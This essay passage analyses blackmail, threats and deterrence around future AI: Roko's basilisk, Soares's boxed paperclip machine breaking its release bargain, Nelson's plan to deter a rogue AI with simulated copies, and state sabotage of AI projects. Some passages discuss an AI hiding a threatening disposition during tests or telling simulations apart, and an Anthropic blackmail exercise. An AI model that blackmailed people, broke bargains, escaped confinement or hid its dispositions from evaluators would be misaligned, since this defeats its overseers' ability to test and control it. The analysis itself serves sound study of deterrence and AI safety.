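Later work has clarified the conditions without removing these difficulties. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) considers commitments that others can verify only afterwards. It gives efficient ways to tell whether a safe Pareto improvement exists in some cases, but proves that the problem is computationally hard in others. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) warns that AI systems or their supervisors might make other commitments first and so rule out these improvements. The Center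 on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* reports that outside participants at a February workshop stressed the need for more conceptual work and for tests of clearly bad behavior in models. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out how such tests might work. Much of this research comes from one small group of collaborators, and nobody has yet shown that the methods reduce harm in a real dispute.

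### Weak targets

For all these methods, at least one side must be able to discover the other's policy and respond to it. Nate Soares, who developed functional decision theory with Yudkowsky, argues that following the theory would not by itself lead a powerful agent to treat a target well if the target can't do this. Such an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the predictor's decision depends on the agent's choice. If someone fills the boxes regardless of what the agent will do, it takes both. In a prisoner's dilemma, it can cooperate with a partner whose choice depends on its own, but it normally defects against a rock with "cooperate" written on it.

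Soares imagines people who have locked up a machine that wants only to make paperclips. They offer to release it in return for half of everything it can later reach. Once free, it would get twice as many paperclips by breaking the bargain. It has a reason to keep the bargain only if the people could tell whether it would do so, and would have kept it locked up if not. If they released it on a hopeful guess, it has no such reason, because they would have released a treacherous machine on the same guess. Soares also thinks a sufficiently capable machine would break out.

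Soares expects the machine to ignore threats from weaker agents too. If they threaten it because the threat might work, its best policy is to be known for not giving in. To change its behavior, they would have to be willing to carry out the threat even knowing that this would achieve nothing, and Soares doubts that such willingness would be enough. His argument rests partly on a guess about which other agents the machine expects to meet, since giving in to one threat could invite others. If the guess is right, weaker agents can't rely on a stronger agent's rationality to protect them. A promise to punish blackmail will deter a powerful blackmailer only if the target, or someone acting for it, can detect the blackmail and leave the blackmailer worse off for it.

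## Whether a future agent's threats make its creation less likely

An agent that doesn't exist yet may one day be far stronger than anyone alive now, but it still needs people to build it. Although they have no legal recourse against it, they can make it less likely to exist. If its threats would provoke them to do so, it might be better off threatening nobody. A 2015 comment on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* claims that threats can have this effect.

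### What Roko argued

The dispute behind the comment began in July 2010. According to LessWrong's history of the affair, a user called Roko posted a thought experiment now called Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile whose glance kills. Roko had in mind a benevolent AI of the kind Yudkowsky had sketched under the name coherent extrapolated volition, which would pursue human goals while leaving room for moral progress. Such an AI would want to exist as soon as possible, so Roko thought it might have bound itself to punish people who knew about risks to humanity's survival but did not give all their disposable income to reducing them. Fear of the punishment would bring in donations, which would make the AI's creation more likely. He expected it to single out people who had thought about this argument, because they were better placed to work out what it would do.

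The history explains how an agent's threat could influence people before the agent exists. Alice lives now and knows exactly what program Bob, a later agent, will run. The program does things Alice likes if she left Bob a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. If she is certain that Bob will exist, she has a reason to pay, even though Bob has not contacted her. Writers on the subject call this acausal blackmail, because the threat works through Alice's prediction rather than through anything Bob causes. Here the target predicts the blackmailer, which is the reverse of mechanical blackmail.

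Roko concluded that nobody should build a powerful AI that reasons this way, not that people should donate. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* gives his conclusion only as the possibility that a future AI would punish people who didn't help it, and some press reports turned the argument into advice to start helping. The mistake is easy to make because someone who accepts that a certain AI would punish non-helpers can respond either by helping or by trying to prevent anyone from building it.

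In the original thread, a reader named Gerard objected that threats of torture would bring a "bloodthirsty pitchfork-wielding mob" to the gates of the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organization, rather than raise money for it. Roko agreed and said he was on the mob's side. The threat he had imagined had turned him against the planned design, and he wanted the institute to replace it with one that could not use negative incentives against people who were reducing the risks.

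### The claim of 2015

Five years later, a commenter argued that Roko had been right, given three assumptions that Yudkowsky seemed to hold. These were that a future AI will be powerful enough to torture people, even after they have died; that it will follow some form of utilitarian ethics, which judges acts by the total good they do; and that it will use a decision theory under which it takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

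The reply, apparently by Rob Bensinger, who wrote the post, gave four reasons to reject the argument. An agent that can bind itself to carry out threats can presumably also bind itself to ignore them. A superintelligent agent would rather trick people into expecting punishment than spend resources on punishing them. Yudkowsky's institute had not endorsed utilitarianism in the relevant sense. The reason that matters here is that rational agents have an incentive to punish attempted blackmail harshly to discourage it, so threatening "can actually decrease an agent's probability of being created, all else being equal".

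The comment doesn't say how people could punish an agent that does not exist yet. They can harm it only by making it less likely to exist. Someone who ignores the threat is refusing, because she only withholds the help the agent wants, while someone who works against the agent's creation is punishing it, because she leaves it worse off than if it had not threatened her.

Suppose *N* people take the threat seriously. A share *c* of them help, and each helper raises the agent's chance of creation by *a*. A share *r* oppose it, and each opponent lowers that chance by *b*. The rest carry on as before. The threat changes the agent's chance of creation by *N*(*ca* − *rb*), so it backfires when *rb* exceeds *ca*. The table assumes that *N* is 1,000, *a* is 1 unit and *b* is 3 units.

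| Response to the threat | Gain from helpers | Loss from opponents | Change in the chance of creation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone ignores it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% help and nobody opposes | 100 | 0 | +100 |
| 10% help and 3% oppose | 100 | 90 | +10 |
| 10% help and 5% oppose | 100 | 150 | −50 |

Ignoring the threat can reduce the agent's gain to zero, but it can't make the agent lose anything by adopting a policy of threatening. If some people help and the rest ignore the threat, the agent still gains. Opposition can make the threat harmful to the agent. With these numbers, the threat starts to harm the agent when one person in thirty opposes it, even though three times as many people help.

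The number of people who hear about the threat affects the size of the change but not its direction. Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post and banned the subject for several years, and according to the site's history, the ban drew attention to it. If 10,000 people had taken the threat seriously instead of 1,000, a loss of 50 would have become a loss of 500, and a gain of 10 would have become a gain of 100.

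### When opposition outweighs help

The example makes each opponent three times as effective as each helper, which may be too generous to the claim. Suppose ten independent projects each have a 10% chance of building the threatening agent. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 65%. Shutting down one project lowers that chance by 3.9 percentage points, less than it would if there were only one project. Starting an eleventh raises it by 3.5 points. If closing a project takes as much effort as starting one, an opponent is only about 1.1 times as effective as a helper, and 9% of people would have to oppose the agent to cancel out the 10% who help.

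A threat can also drive away people who were already helping. One commenter under the 2015 post said that if he knew an AI was going to torture anyone, he would not invest a cent in creating it. In the row of the table where 3% oppose, the agent gains 10. If another 2% of people had each been contributing 1 unit and now stop, the agent loses 10 instead, even if opposition stays at 3%.

This matters most for an agent that people would otherwise want. Roko's AI was supposed to be benevolent, and the people who understood the argument best were often those most interested in building such an AI. An AI that wants only to make paperclips has no willing supporters to lose, and many people would oppose it whether or not it threatened them. The model includes only opponents added by the threat. If the threat frightens 10% into helping and adds only 1% to the opposition, the agent gains 70. *Roko's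 basilisk may work on humans*, a post that doubts the usual refutations, considers Roko's benevolent AI unlikely to exist. Its own definition drops benevolence and covers any future superintelligent AI with a goal that depends on its own existence. The mob argument is weaker against this agent because it has less goodwill to lose.

A harsher threat probably frightens more people into helping the agent, but it also gives more people a reason to fight it. The agent might therefore do best with a mild threat or a reward. The commenter who would not invest a cent in a torturer accepted a version in which a future AI only rewards those who made the world safer, perhaps by paying them a basic income of two million dollars instead of one, or by naming streets after them. Such a promise gives hardly anyone a reason to resist. If it led 6% to help and nobody to oppose, the agent would gain 60, more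 than from the threat in the table that 3% oppose.

So far, very few people seem to have changed their behavior either way. Bensinger's post notes that websites describe the basilisk as an argument for giving money without citing anyone who used it that way. The site's history quotes the user Gwern, who thought only a few members took it very seriously, and Roko, who reported that one person at the institute had terrible nightmares. In *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, a short discussion thread, one participant doubts that the basilisk has ever changed how much anyone invests in beneficial AI. He had, however, met two people who hoped a future AI would reward them for projects that made its creation more likely. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* gives more weight to the fact that the idea deeply disturbs many people, and expects some of them to act on it. But a frightened person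 may help create the AI, oppose its creation or do neither. All these people were reacting to an informal argument, so their behavior is weak evidence about how people would respond to an agent whose program they could read.

### What people can predict

The agent's punishments would come too late to affect whether it is created, but people's expectations of how it will behave do affect this. A threatening disposition therefore gains the agent helpers or opponents only if people can tell whether the agent has it.

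Suppose people would put the chance that an agent will punish them at 30% if it really has that disposition and at 28% if it doesn't. Suppose also that the agent would lose 50 units if everyone were certain of the punishment, and that its loss is proportional to their confidence. An agent with the disposition then loses 15 units and one without it loses 14, a difference of only 1. Nearly all the loss comes from suspicion that both agents face, and an agent can't avoid it by deciding not to threaten. The 2015 claim holds in full only if people's predictions follow the agent's real disposition.

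In a 2014 discussion on Reddit, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried. Alice had Bob's exact program, while people today have only general arguments about what a superintelligent AI might want. This point equally weakens Roko's argument and the claim that threats backfire, since people opposing the AI would need the same knowledge as those helping it.

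Another commenter under Bensinger's post argued that a weak connection between two agents' decisions can be enough when the stakes are high. In a prisoner's dilemma, it could be rational to cooperate even if that only lowered the other player's chance of defecting from 100% to 99%. By the same reasoning, a future agent might adopt a policy of punishing people if that made them 1% more likely to expect punishment, provided the policy took few enough resources. But expecting punishment would lead some people to oppose the agent as well as leading others to help it. If people can predict the agent only weakly, both effects are smaller, but whichever was larger remains larger.

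A threatened person must also estimate several probabilities. In the running example, paying 10 to avoid a harm of 50 is worthwhile only if the risk is above 20%. For a future agent, that risk is the chance that the agent will exist, multiplied by the chance that it would punish people who did not help it, multiplied by the chance that it could identify and harm this particular person. If those chances are 50%, 10% and 50%, the risk is 2.5%, and paying is worthwhile only if the threatened harm exceeds 400. Roko suggested that even a 1% probability should worry his readers. At 1%, the harm would have to exceed 1,000.

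Because imagined harms have no upper limit, a threat can be so enormous that even a minute chance of it appears to outweigh everything else. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger makes such a threat. A common answer is that equally enormous possibilities favor refusing and cancel out the threat. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* denies that this answer applies here, because the mugger's story is arbitrary, whereas a superintelligent AI could arise on this planet within a few decades and the people it threatens would have a causal connection to it. This distinction is fair when the question is whether a powerful AI will exist, but it gives much less reason to think that the AI would punish those who failed to help it.

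People may need less certainty to oppose the agent's creation than to help with it. Someone asked to hand over all her spare income will want fairly strong evidence that the threat is real. A maker choosing between two otherwise equal designs can reject the one that seems slightly more likely to torture people, even if the chance is far below 20%. This difference supports the 2015 claim, but only where a comparable design is available.

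### Whether the agent would carry out the threat

Once the agent exists, punishing people for their past inaction can't make it exist any earlier. Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle to Roko's argument, and a newcomer to the 2015 thread asked about it too. A causal decision theorist in the agent's position would therefore punish nobody.

The prosecutors in *Blackmail, continued* make an example of someone who resists in order to intimidate later targets. The agent also lacks this reason to punish, because by the time it can punish anyone, everyone who could have helped create it has already decided whether to. It has no later targets unless it also wants something from people who are still alive.

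Decision theories that allow cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma could give the agent a different reason to punish non-helpers. A future agent following Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, an earlier relative of functional decision theory, might punish them because people had predicted it would and would have predicted otherwise if its policy had been different.

Bensinger's second reason was that such an agent would still prefer to be feared without using resources to punish anyone. The critic answered that this contradicts the assumption about Newcomb's problem, since an agent that benefits from a prediction and then does the opposite behaves like someone who takes both boxes. The reply compares blackmail with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a blackmailer makes five demands. It would most like the frightened target to meet most or all of them, and to use no resources on punishment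 itself, however many the target ignored. In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box because the puzzle assumes that nobody can fool the predictor. People trying to predict a superintelligent AI are much easier to fool, so an agent that would take one box might still not carry out its threats.

Somebody then asked how people could know that the AI's threats are empty if it is clever enough to convince them that it will torture them. The answer in the thread is that the AI could fool people once it existed, but a person today has only a rough idea of it, which can't fool her. She knows that it would prefer to bluff, so she expects a bluff. Another commenter remarked that the AI needs to convince people who are around before it exists.

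The point about bluffing and the claim about punishing blackmail are better understood as covering different cases, though the reply presents the second as a stronger version of the first. If everyone is sure the threat is empty, nobody has to fear it and there is less reason to organize against the agent, so the agent gains nothing and loses little. If people believe the threat, it brings the agent both helpers and opponents, and the result depends on how many there are of each.

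*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* supposes that the agent could exist in many possible worlds and could punish people in only a few of them, picked at random. This might make carrying out the threat less of a burden on average. But it would also reduce the risk to each person who refuses, so the agent would have to threaten something worse. If it punished people in only one world in a hundred, the harm would have to be a hundred times as large to exert the same pressure.

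The thread *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* considers another motive for punishing. An agent might fear that it lives in a simulation, and punish others to avoid being punished itself. The opening post imagines a universe full of simulated people, made by agents who decided to create and punish observers who refuse to do the same. If one real person in ten thousand ever thinks about this question, but almost every simulated person does, then someone who thinks about it should multiply their odds of being in such a simulation by 10,000, for example from one in a million to about one in a hundred.

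The post's author later doubted the calculation. Under both stories, exactly one observer is this particular person, so the number of similar observers may not be evidence. A participant in the thread added that an agent with this fear would focus on pleasing whoever might be simulating it. It probably would not spend effort on long-dead people with no remaining power unless the simulator demanded it. Each agent would then need another agent above it that demanded punishment, and the argument gives no independent reason to expect such a demand.

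### Objections to the claim

The commenter who defended Roko's reasoning also replied that people can't reliably commit themselves in advance, and that being first would not protect them anyway. If Alice predicts that Bob will threaten her and ignore her commitments, she has no incentive to commit, even though Bob has not been born. The same difficulty arises with any committed blackmailer.

The response was that humans don't follow any decision theory consistently. They give in to some ordinary blackmail and resist the rest, so if many people took a future agent's threats seriously, some would presumably give in and others would resist. The model reflects this assumption by including both helpers and opponents. But people can resist by just ignoring the threat, which doesn't reduce the agent's chance of creation, so the claim depends on some resisters doing more than that.

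Another participant thought that people carry out unprofitable commitments all the time. He gave the example of a shopper who always drives to the cheapest store, even when the petrol costs more than he saves, and so forces nearby stores to compete on price. When somebody objected that such shoppers just don't notice what the driving costs them, he answered that this explains why they have the commitment and doesn't show that they lack it. The example suggests that people might oppose a threatening agent even if it left them worse off. It is less convincing as evidence that many would, since each opponent would be working mostly for other people's benefit and could leave the work to them.

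The critic also objected that the claim tacitly assumes a rule against blackmail, which a utilitarian AI would not have. Bensinger replied that he was not assuming a rule. He argued that humans and AI systems both have reasons to discourage blackmail, which make it more likely to backfire. In the model, an agent that cares only about results would refrain from threatening people when *rb* exceeds *ca*, and would threaten them otherwise. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it also shows that the claim offers no protection when helpers outweigh opponents.

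### Rival agents

The calculations so far assume that people have to consider only the threatening agent. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* also discusses a doubt raised by a user called Interstice, who suggested that many different future AIs might compete for influence over the same people. An agent that punishes people for not helping it may have a rival that punishes them for helping it. Somebody who can't tell which is more likely to exist has no reason to obey either. In the model, someone who helps one agent would then often be opposing another.

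The post describes this as suspicious, because the agents involved are supposed to be very good at coordinating without communication and could agree not to work against one another. Perhaps they could, but a deal between two future agents helps neither recruit people today unless those people can work out its terms, which requires even more knowledge than predicting a single agent.

Competition for support could also lead future agents to replace threats with promises. A commenter under Bensinger's post imagined a series of rival agents. The first threatens everyone who doesn't help but also rewards those who do, which attracts more support than a threat alone. The next offers the same terms for a tiny contribution instead of a lifetime's work. The last keeps the reward and drops the threat, because most people would rather help an agent that harms nobody. By this reasoning, a threatening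 agent would lose support to a kinder rival even if nobody set out to punish it.

A second commenter objected that the agents don't have to keep their promises, so the winner might be the best liar. He also doubted that tiny contributions would be enough, because they would bring in resources too slowly. If each of the 1,000 people gave so little that she raised the chance of creation by 0.01 units instead of 1, together they would add only 10. Both points are sound. A promise from an agent that does not exist yet is as hard to verify as a threat, and the agent would be tempted to break it. But a doubtful promise gives people less reason to stop the agent than a doubtful threat does.

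### Deterrence and selection

A response from people today could keep threatening agents from existing in two ways. An agent could decide not to threaten because it expects the response (deterrence), or makers could reject designs that would threaten people (selection). Selection does not rely on the agent changing its decision.

Deterring an agent that does not exist yet is strange, because the agent can't weigh anything before its creation, and afterwards its creation is a settled fact. An agent that follows causal decision theory would therefore not give up a threat in order to have been created, though it would also have no motive to punish people for not helping. An agent that follows functional decision theory might have that motive, but it would also take into account the opposition its threats provoke, because helpers and opponents both respond to a prediction of what it will do.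 The kind of reasoning that makes Roko's threat possible thus also makes deterrence possible, provided the agent expects that people can predict it and that its chances of being created depend more on the opponents than on the helpers.

Selection doesn't depend on how the agent reasons. Roko asked for selection when he proposed a different design, and Yudkowsky's view also supports it, since he denied that an AI that tortures or blackmails people could count as friendly. Both acts are contrary to common human values. The critic in the 2015 thread noticed that anyone who builds in a constraint against blackmail has taken the possibility seriously and has probably given up on a purely utilitarian AI. To that extent, such a maker has accepted Roko's conclusion without necessarily accepting that the threat would work.

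Suppose makers consider 100 designs, of which 30 would threaten people. They test them all, reject 80% of the threatening ones and wrongly reject 10% of the rest. That leaves 6 threatening designs and 63 harmless ones, so the threatening share falls from 30% to about 9%. No design has changed its behavior or foreseen the makers' response. Someone who saw only the AIs the makers built might conclude that the prospect of rejection had deterred them from making threats.

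Tests of existing models can support selection in this sense. The AI developer Anthropic staged an exercise about blackmail. A member of its alignment-science team told the writer Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the team wanted something to describe to policymakers, with "results that are visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Makers can retrain or withhold a model that behaves badly in such a test, and policymakers who hear about it may demand that they do. A staged exercise can't show that a model refrained from blackmail because it expected such a reaction. The model also already existed, so its threats could not have helped bring about its creation.

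Selection fails when a threatening design behaves harmlessly in tests. If half of the 30 threatening designs did this, the makers would catch only 12. The other 18 would remain alongside the 63 harmless designs, making up about 22% of those left. But a design that hid its disposition could not frighten anyone into helping before its creation. Roko's threat works only if people know what the agent will do, and that knowledge would also let its makers reject it.

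## Whether people today can deter a future agent or its makers

Rejecting dangerous designs works only while people control what gets built. Someone who expects people to lose that control could announce a punishment now and hope it influences later behavior. They could threaten the future agent or the companies and governments that might build it.

### A promise to simulate hostile AIs

In 2007, Rolf Nelson suggested a way to deter a hostile AI that doesn't exist yet. He asked a mailing list to imagine that one of two things will happen in 2040. Either somebody builds a friendly AI, or somebody accidentally releases a rogue AI whose only goal is to carry out a calculation, C, to 400 decimal places. The rogue AI is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware, which would kill everyone, and nothing people do beforehand can affect which AI arrives.

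If the rogue AI arrives, nobody will be able to punish it. Nelson proposed punishing a copy of it if a friendly AI arrived instead. He would publicly promise to ask the friendly AI to create a copy of the rogue AI, with the same goals, beliefs and observations, and run the copy until it was about to decide whether to destroy humanity. He would switch the copy off before it finished C if it chose to destroy humanity, and let it finish if it didn't. A real rogue AI would have found the promise on the internet and couldn't be sure that it wasn't the copy. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, calls this the most explicit early proposal for controlling a future AI with a message.

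### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Nelson later came across a similar plan aimed at a human being. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga (2004) imagines Dr. Evil in an impregnable base on the moon, ready to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, writes to tell him that it has made a duplicate of him in a replica of the base. The duplicate has exactly the same experiences and is reading the same letter. The Force will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes. Dr. Evil doesn't care about duplicates, but he can no longer be certain that he isn't one. Elga argues that he should consider the two possibilities equally likely, and therefore surrender.

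Elga describes a man called Al to show that the probability should be exactly one half. While Al sleeps, experimenters toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him whatever the result. Al and his duplicate then wake with the same memories. The coin did not affect the duplication, so a man who wakes should give heads a 10% probability, and should still give it 10% if he then learns that he is Al.

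In the disputed step, the man instead learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga says he should still give heads a 10% probability. Elga compares this with an experiment in which only one man wakes, Al after heads and the duplicate after tails. Somebody would wake with Al's memories in either case, so the man who wakes learns nothing about the coin. If all three claims hold, "tails and Al" and "tails and the duplicate" must have a probability of 45% each, and the two heads cases 5% each. A man who wakes in the original experiment is therefore 50% likely to be Al.

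Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, reply that this reasoning is circular. Suppose the man who wakes is 90% sure that he is Al, and the coin had a 10% chance of landing heads. The probability that he is Al and the coin landed heads is then 9% (0.9 × 0.1), and so is the probability that he is the duplicate and it landed tails (0.1 × 0.9). If he learns that one of these is true, the probability of heads should rise to 50%. It stays at 10% only if he started out 50% sure of being Al, which is what Elga set out to prove. Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, compares the mistake to the reasoning that leads people to keep their first door in the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle in which switching doubles the chance of winning. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects that principles like Elga's usually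 involve confusing risk with uncertainty.

Azhar and colleagues still think assigning equal probabilities is very reasonable when there is no reason to favor either possibility. But deterrence doesn't require a probability of exactly one half. If torture would be ten times as bad for Dr. Evil as giving up his plans, he should surrender whenever he thinks the chance he is the duplicate is above one in eleven.

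Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with the conclusion, because Dr. Evil could have protected himself. He could have filled his base with hundreds of brains in vats, each with experiences matching his own, and arranged to torture any that surrendered. He would then have read the letter, concluded that he was probably one of those brains, and refused to surrender. The Philosophy Defense Force could have responded by creating thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil by creating millions. Nelson suspected that Elga would not surrender if he faced the choice, though he admitted that nobody could test this.

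Elga's principle also gives Nelson's plan less support than the resemblance suggests, because it covers only individuals who exist in the same possible world, as Dr. Evil and his duplicate do. Nelson's copy exists only if the friendly AI arrives, while the original exists only if the rogue AI does. Elga calls it absurd to treat indistinguishable situations in different possible worlds as equally likely, because everyone would then have to take seriously that they might be a brain in a vat. The rogue AI would therefore have to estimate how likely each possible world was.

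### An AI that makes itself unable to understand threats

A critic of Nelson's plan argued that a rogue AI would have a reason, before it first looked at the outside world, to make itself unable to understand such promises. Anyone who later simulated the AI would find that it had already done so and would see no point in making the promise, which creates another commitment race.

The critic then considered people who would carry out the promise anyway. Let *Pg* be the AI's chance of completing its calculation if it spares the Earth. Let *Pb* be its chance if it converts the Earth into hardware, which is higher because nobody could then switch it off. Let *Pn* be the AI's estimate of the probability that it is not in a simulation. An AI that can't understand the promise destroys humanity and can finish the calculation only if it is not in a simulation, so it succeeds with probability *Pb*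 × *Pn*. An AI that understands the promise and complies succeeds with probability *Pg*. The AI should therefore modify itself to be unable to understand the promise only if *Pb* × *Pn* exceeds *Pg*.

If *Pb* is 0.9 and *Pg* is 0.8, the AI modifies itself when *Pn* is above about 0.89, so a chance of simulation just over 11% is enough to deter it. If sparing humanity lowered its chance of success only from 0.9 to 0.899, about a one-in-900 chance of simulation would be enough.

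An AI that understood the promise and ignored it would also succeed with probability *Pb* × *Pn*, so if people are certain to keep the promise, self-modification gives the AI no advantage over defiance. It helps only against people who would give up on finding that the copy couldn't respond. To deter the AI, people must be ready to create and switch off copies that would never change their behavior. They would do this after a friendly AI had already made them safe, so they would have even less reason to follow through than a blackmail target whose threat of retaliation has failed.

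Nelson's *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012) warns that people may lose the desire to keep their promise, or may keep a vague one in the most convenient and ineffective way. His Open Promise of 2007 was meant to be easy to keep. People would promise to ask a future AI which promise they ought to have made, and then keep that one. That promise could not require more than 0.00001 of their resources or anything blatantly unethical, and it had to bring a benefit on the same tiny scale, such as lowering the chance of humanity's destruction from 50% to just under 49.9995%. A friendly AI might also run the simulations on its own initiative because of the decision theory it followed, which would make a promise today unnecessary.

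### What the AI would have to believe

Turchin sees a weak point in the plan, which is that a rogue AI may doubt that anyone will build a friendly AI, that Nelson will have access to it, or that the friendly AI could model the rogue. If the rogue AI thinks there is a 20% chance of a friendly AI that would run one such copy, and an 80% chance of a real rogue AI, it puts *Pn* at 80%. With the earlier numbers, defiance then succeeds 72% of the time and compliance 80%, so the rogue AI spares humanity. If it put the chance of the friendly case at only 10%, defiance would succeed 81% of the time, so it would defy the threat.

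Nobody knows in advance which rogue AI to copy, since one might want digits of pi and another a large prime number. A participant in a later discussion argued that the range of possible goals is so large that any particular AI should think a simulation very unlikely. But the range also makes any particular rogue AI unlikely to exist in reality. Suppose there are a million equally likely goals, and the friendly AI copies an AI with one of them, chosen at random. An AI with a given goal then has a 0.2 in a million chance of existing as a copy and a 0.8 in a million chance of existing as the original. Given that it exists, it should still put the chance of simulation at 20%. The objection therefore matters mainly if the friendly AI is bad at guessing which rogue AIs people might have built.

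The copy must also be unable to tell that it is in a simulation. A sceptic compared a copy that can tell to the engine software that recognized emissions tests and behaved differently on the road. One answer is that a copy has never experienced reality, so it doesn't know how much detail to expect. This answer is weak if an advanced AI can work out how much computing power a convincing simulation would need and finds that its apparent universe could not supply it.

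### Goals a simulation cannot satisfy

Nelson chose a calculation, C, as the rogue AI's goal because a simulated AI that computes C really has computed C, so switching it off takes away something it wants. An AI that wants paperclips, however, may not count simulated ones. It could reason that if it is in reality, it can safely destroy humanity, and if it is in a simulation, nothing it does will affect the number of real paperclips. To deter it, the simulators would have to promise it real paperclips outside the simulation.

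Such an AI might also want as much of the universe as possible, and people would offer it only a little. Suppose they would give a cooperative copy 0.00001 of the universe's resources, and the AI thinks there is a 20% chance it is in a simulation. Sparing humanity then gains it 0.000002 of those resources on average. The bargain is worthwhile only if sparing humanity would lose it less than 0.0000025 in the real world, where it thinks it is 80% likely to be. Turchin asks an AI to devote one millionth of its resources to people, which would meet this condition. But if the humans it spared had even a one in a thousand chance of stopping it, the risk would far outweigh the reward. Nelson's 2012 list includes this case, in which even a tiny change in the AI's plans carries a minimum loss or risk larger than anything people would offer.

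Nelson also worries that some AIs would never consider the bargain. A rogue AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations, or its makers might have programmed it to assume that its world is real. It might ignore coercion as a matter of policy, or retaliate against it. Other arguments about simulations might also outweigh this one. Nelson observes that humans never seem to change their behavior because of such arguments, and other powerful minds may be no different. For the friendly side, simulating a hostile AI might take too many resources, break ethical rules about creating minds, or let the AI escape.

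Nelson thought the plan would probably fail, but that it might be worth trying because so much was at stake and its chance of success was not negligible. That assessment is fair for a published promise that requires almost nothing from anyone today. But the chance that the plan works would be a poor reason to take fewer precautions with the AI itself.

### Stopping the makers

The makers of a future AI are easier to address than the AI itself because they already exist. Others can deter them by threatening punishment or through denial. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney, 2025) describes deterrence by denial as making an action infeasible or unlikely to succeed. Airport metal detectors discouraged hijackers this way, and a known refusal to pay blackmail works similarly.

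In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to use both denial and the fear of escalation against one another's attempts to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The only state with superintelligence might be able to dominate all the others, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could start covertly, then escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centers.

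Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains mathematically why this would not work in a race for human-level AI. In its nuclear case, a first strike requires an investment of *I*, succeeds with probability *π*, and brings destruction of *D* if it fails. Striking is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. If *I* is 10, *D* is 1,000 and *π* is 10%, victory would have to be worth more than 9,100. But a state that won the AI race would dominate its rivals, so they could not retaliate. If it lost control of its AI, the disaster would ruin them too. Rivals therefore have to act before the project succeeds.

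A project's makers may still try if they lose little by failing. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, point out that a state loses essentially as much by halting its program as it would if a rival sabotaged it. Suppose success is worth 100 to a state and the project requires an investment of 5. If sabotage is the only consequence, the state is deterred only if sabotage is more than 95% likely to work. If its rivals also imposed a penalty of 100 whenever the sabotage worked, a chance of just over 47.5% would be enough.

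### Detection, red lines and escalation

States can sabotage only the AI projects they can find. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that computing power, chips and data centers are poor guides to progress because a better algorithm can matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors, and senior US policymakers said it surprised them. Work spread across many laboratories is even harder to track, and the spying needed to track it can provoke a conflict or help the spying state win the AI race.

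Sabotaging a safe project or missing a dangerous one could be disastrous. Suppose 5 of 100 large projects are dangerous, and intelligence services identify 4 of them but also wrongly flag 10% of the other 95. They would sabotage 13 or 14 projects, only 4 of them dangerous. If they waited for better evidence, they might miss a rapid breakthrough. Arnold fears that each side would strike early because it expected the other to do so.

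Wildeford and Delaney add that no single event in AI development is as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. A state could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. They also doubt that states would carry out the sabotage. In 2018, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says deterrence has some merit but would become dangerously unstable if AI projects grew so resistant to cyberattack that missile strikes were the only option left.

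In Schelling's terms, a state that says it will attack a rival's data center is giving a warning if it would really rather attack than let the rival finish, and making a threat if it would not. Commentators also disagree about the baseline for judging which side is coercive. Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defense. Wildeford and Delaney note that American politicians who negotiated under such pressure could be accused of giving in to blackmail, even if a settlement was in their country's interest.

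### The reply and the alternatives

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without their proposals. States already have the means and motive to sabotage one another, so it is better to agree on inspections and on which steps would provoke which response. They propose a red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do AI research without human involvement. They say most projections put superintelligence months or years after that point, which would leave time to intervene. They also argue that a vague line can deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid with a cyberattack.

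One reply to the objection that a determined state would race anyway is that it would still have to spend resources protecting its project, and might choose less dangerous methods if those were less likely to provoke an attack. That is a real benefit, but a smaller one than preventing superintelligence. The comparison with the power grid is also imperfect, because an attack on the grid would be sudden and obvious, whereas much of the dispute over AI concerns gradual progress that outsiders may not see.

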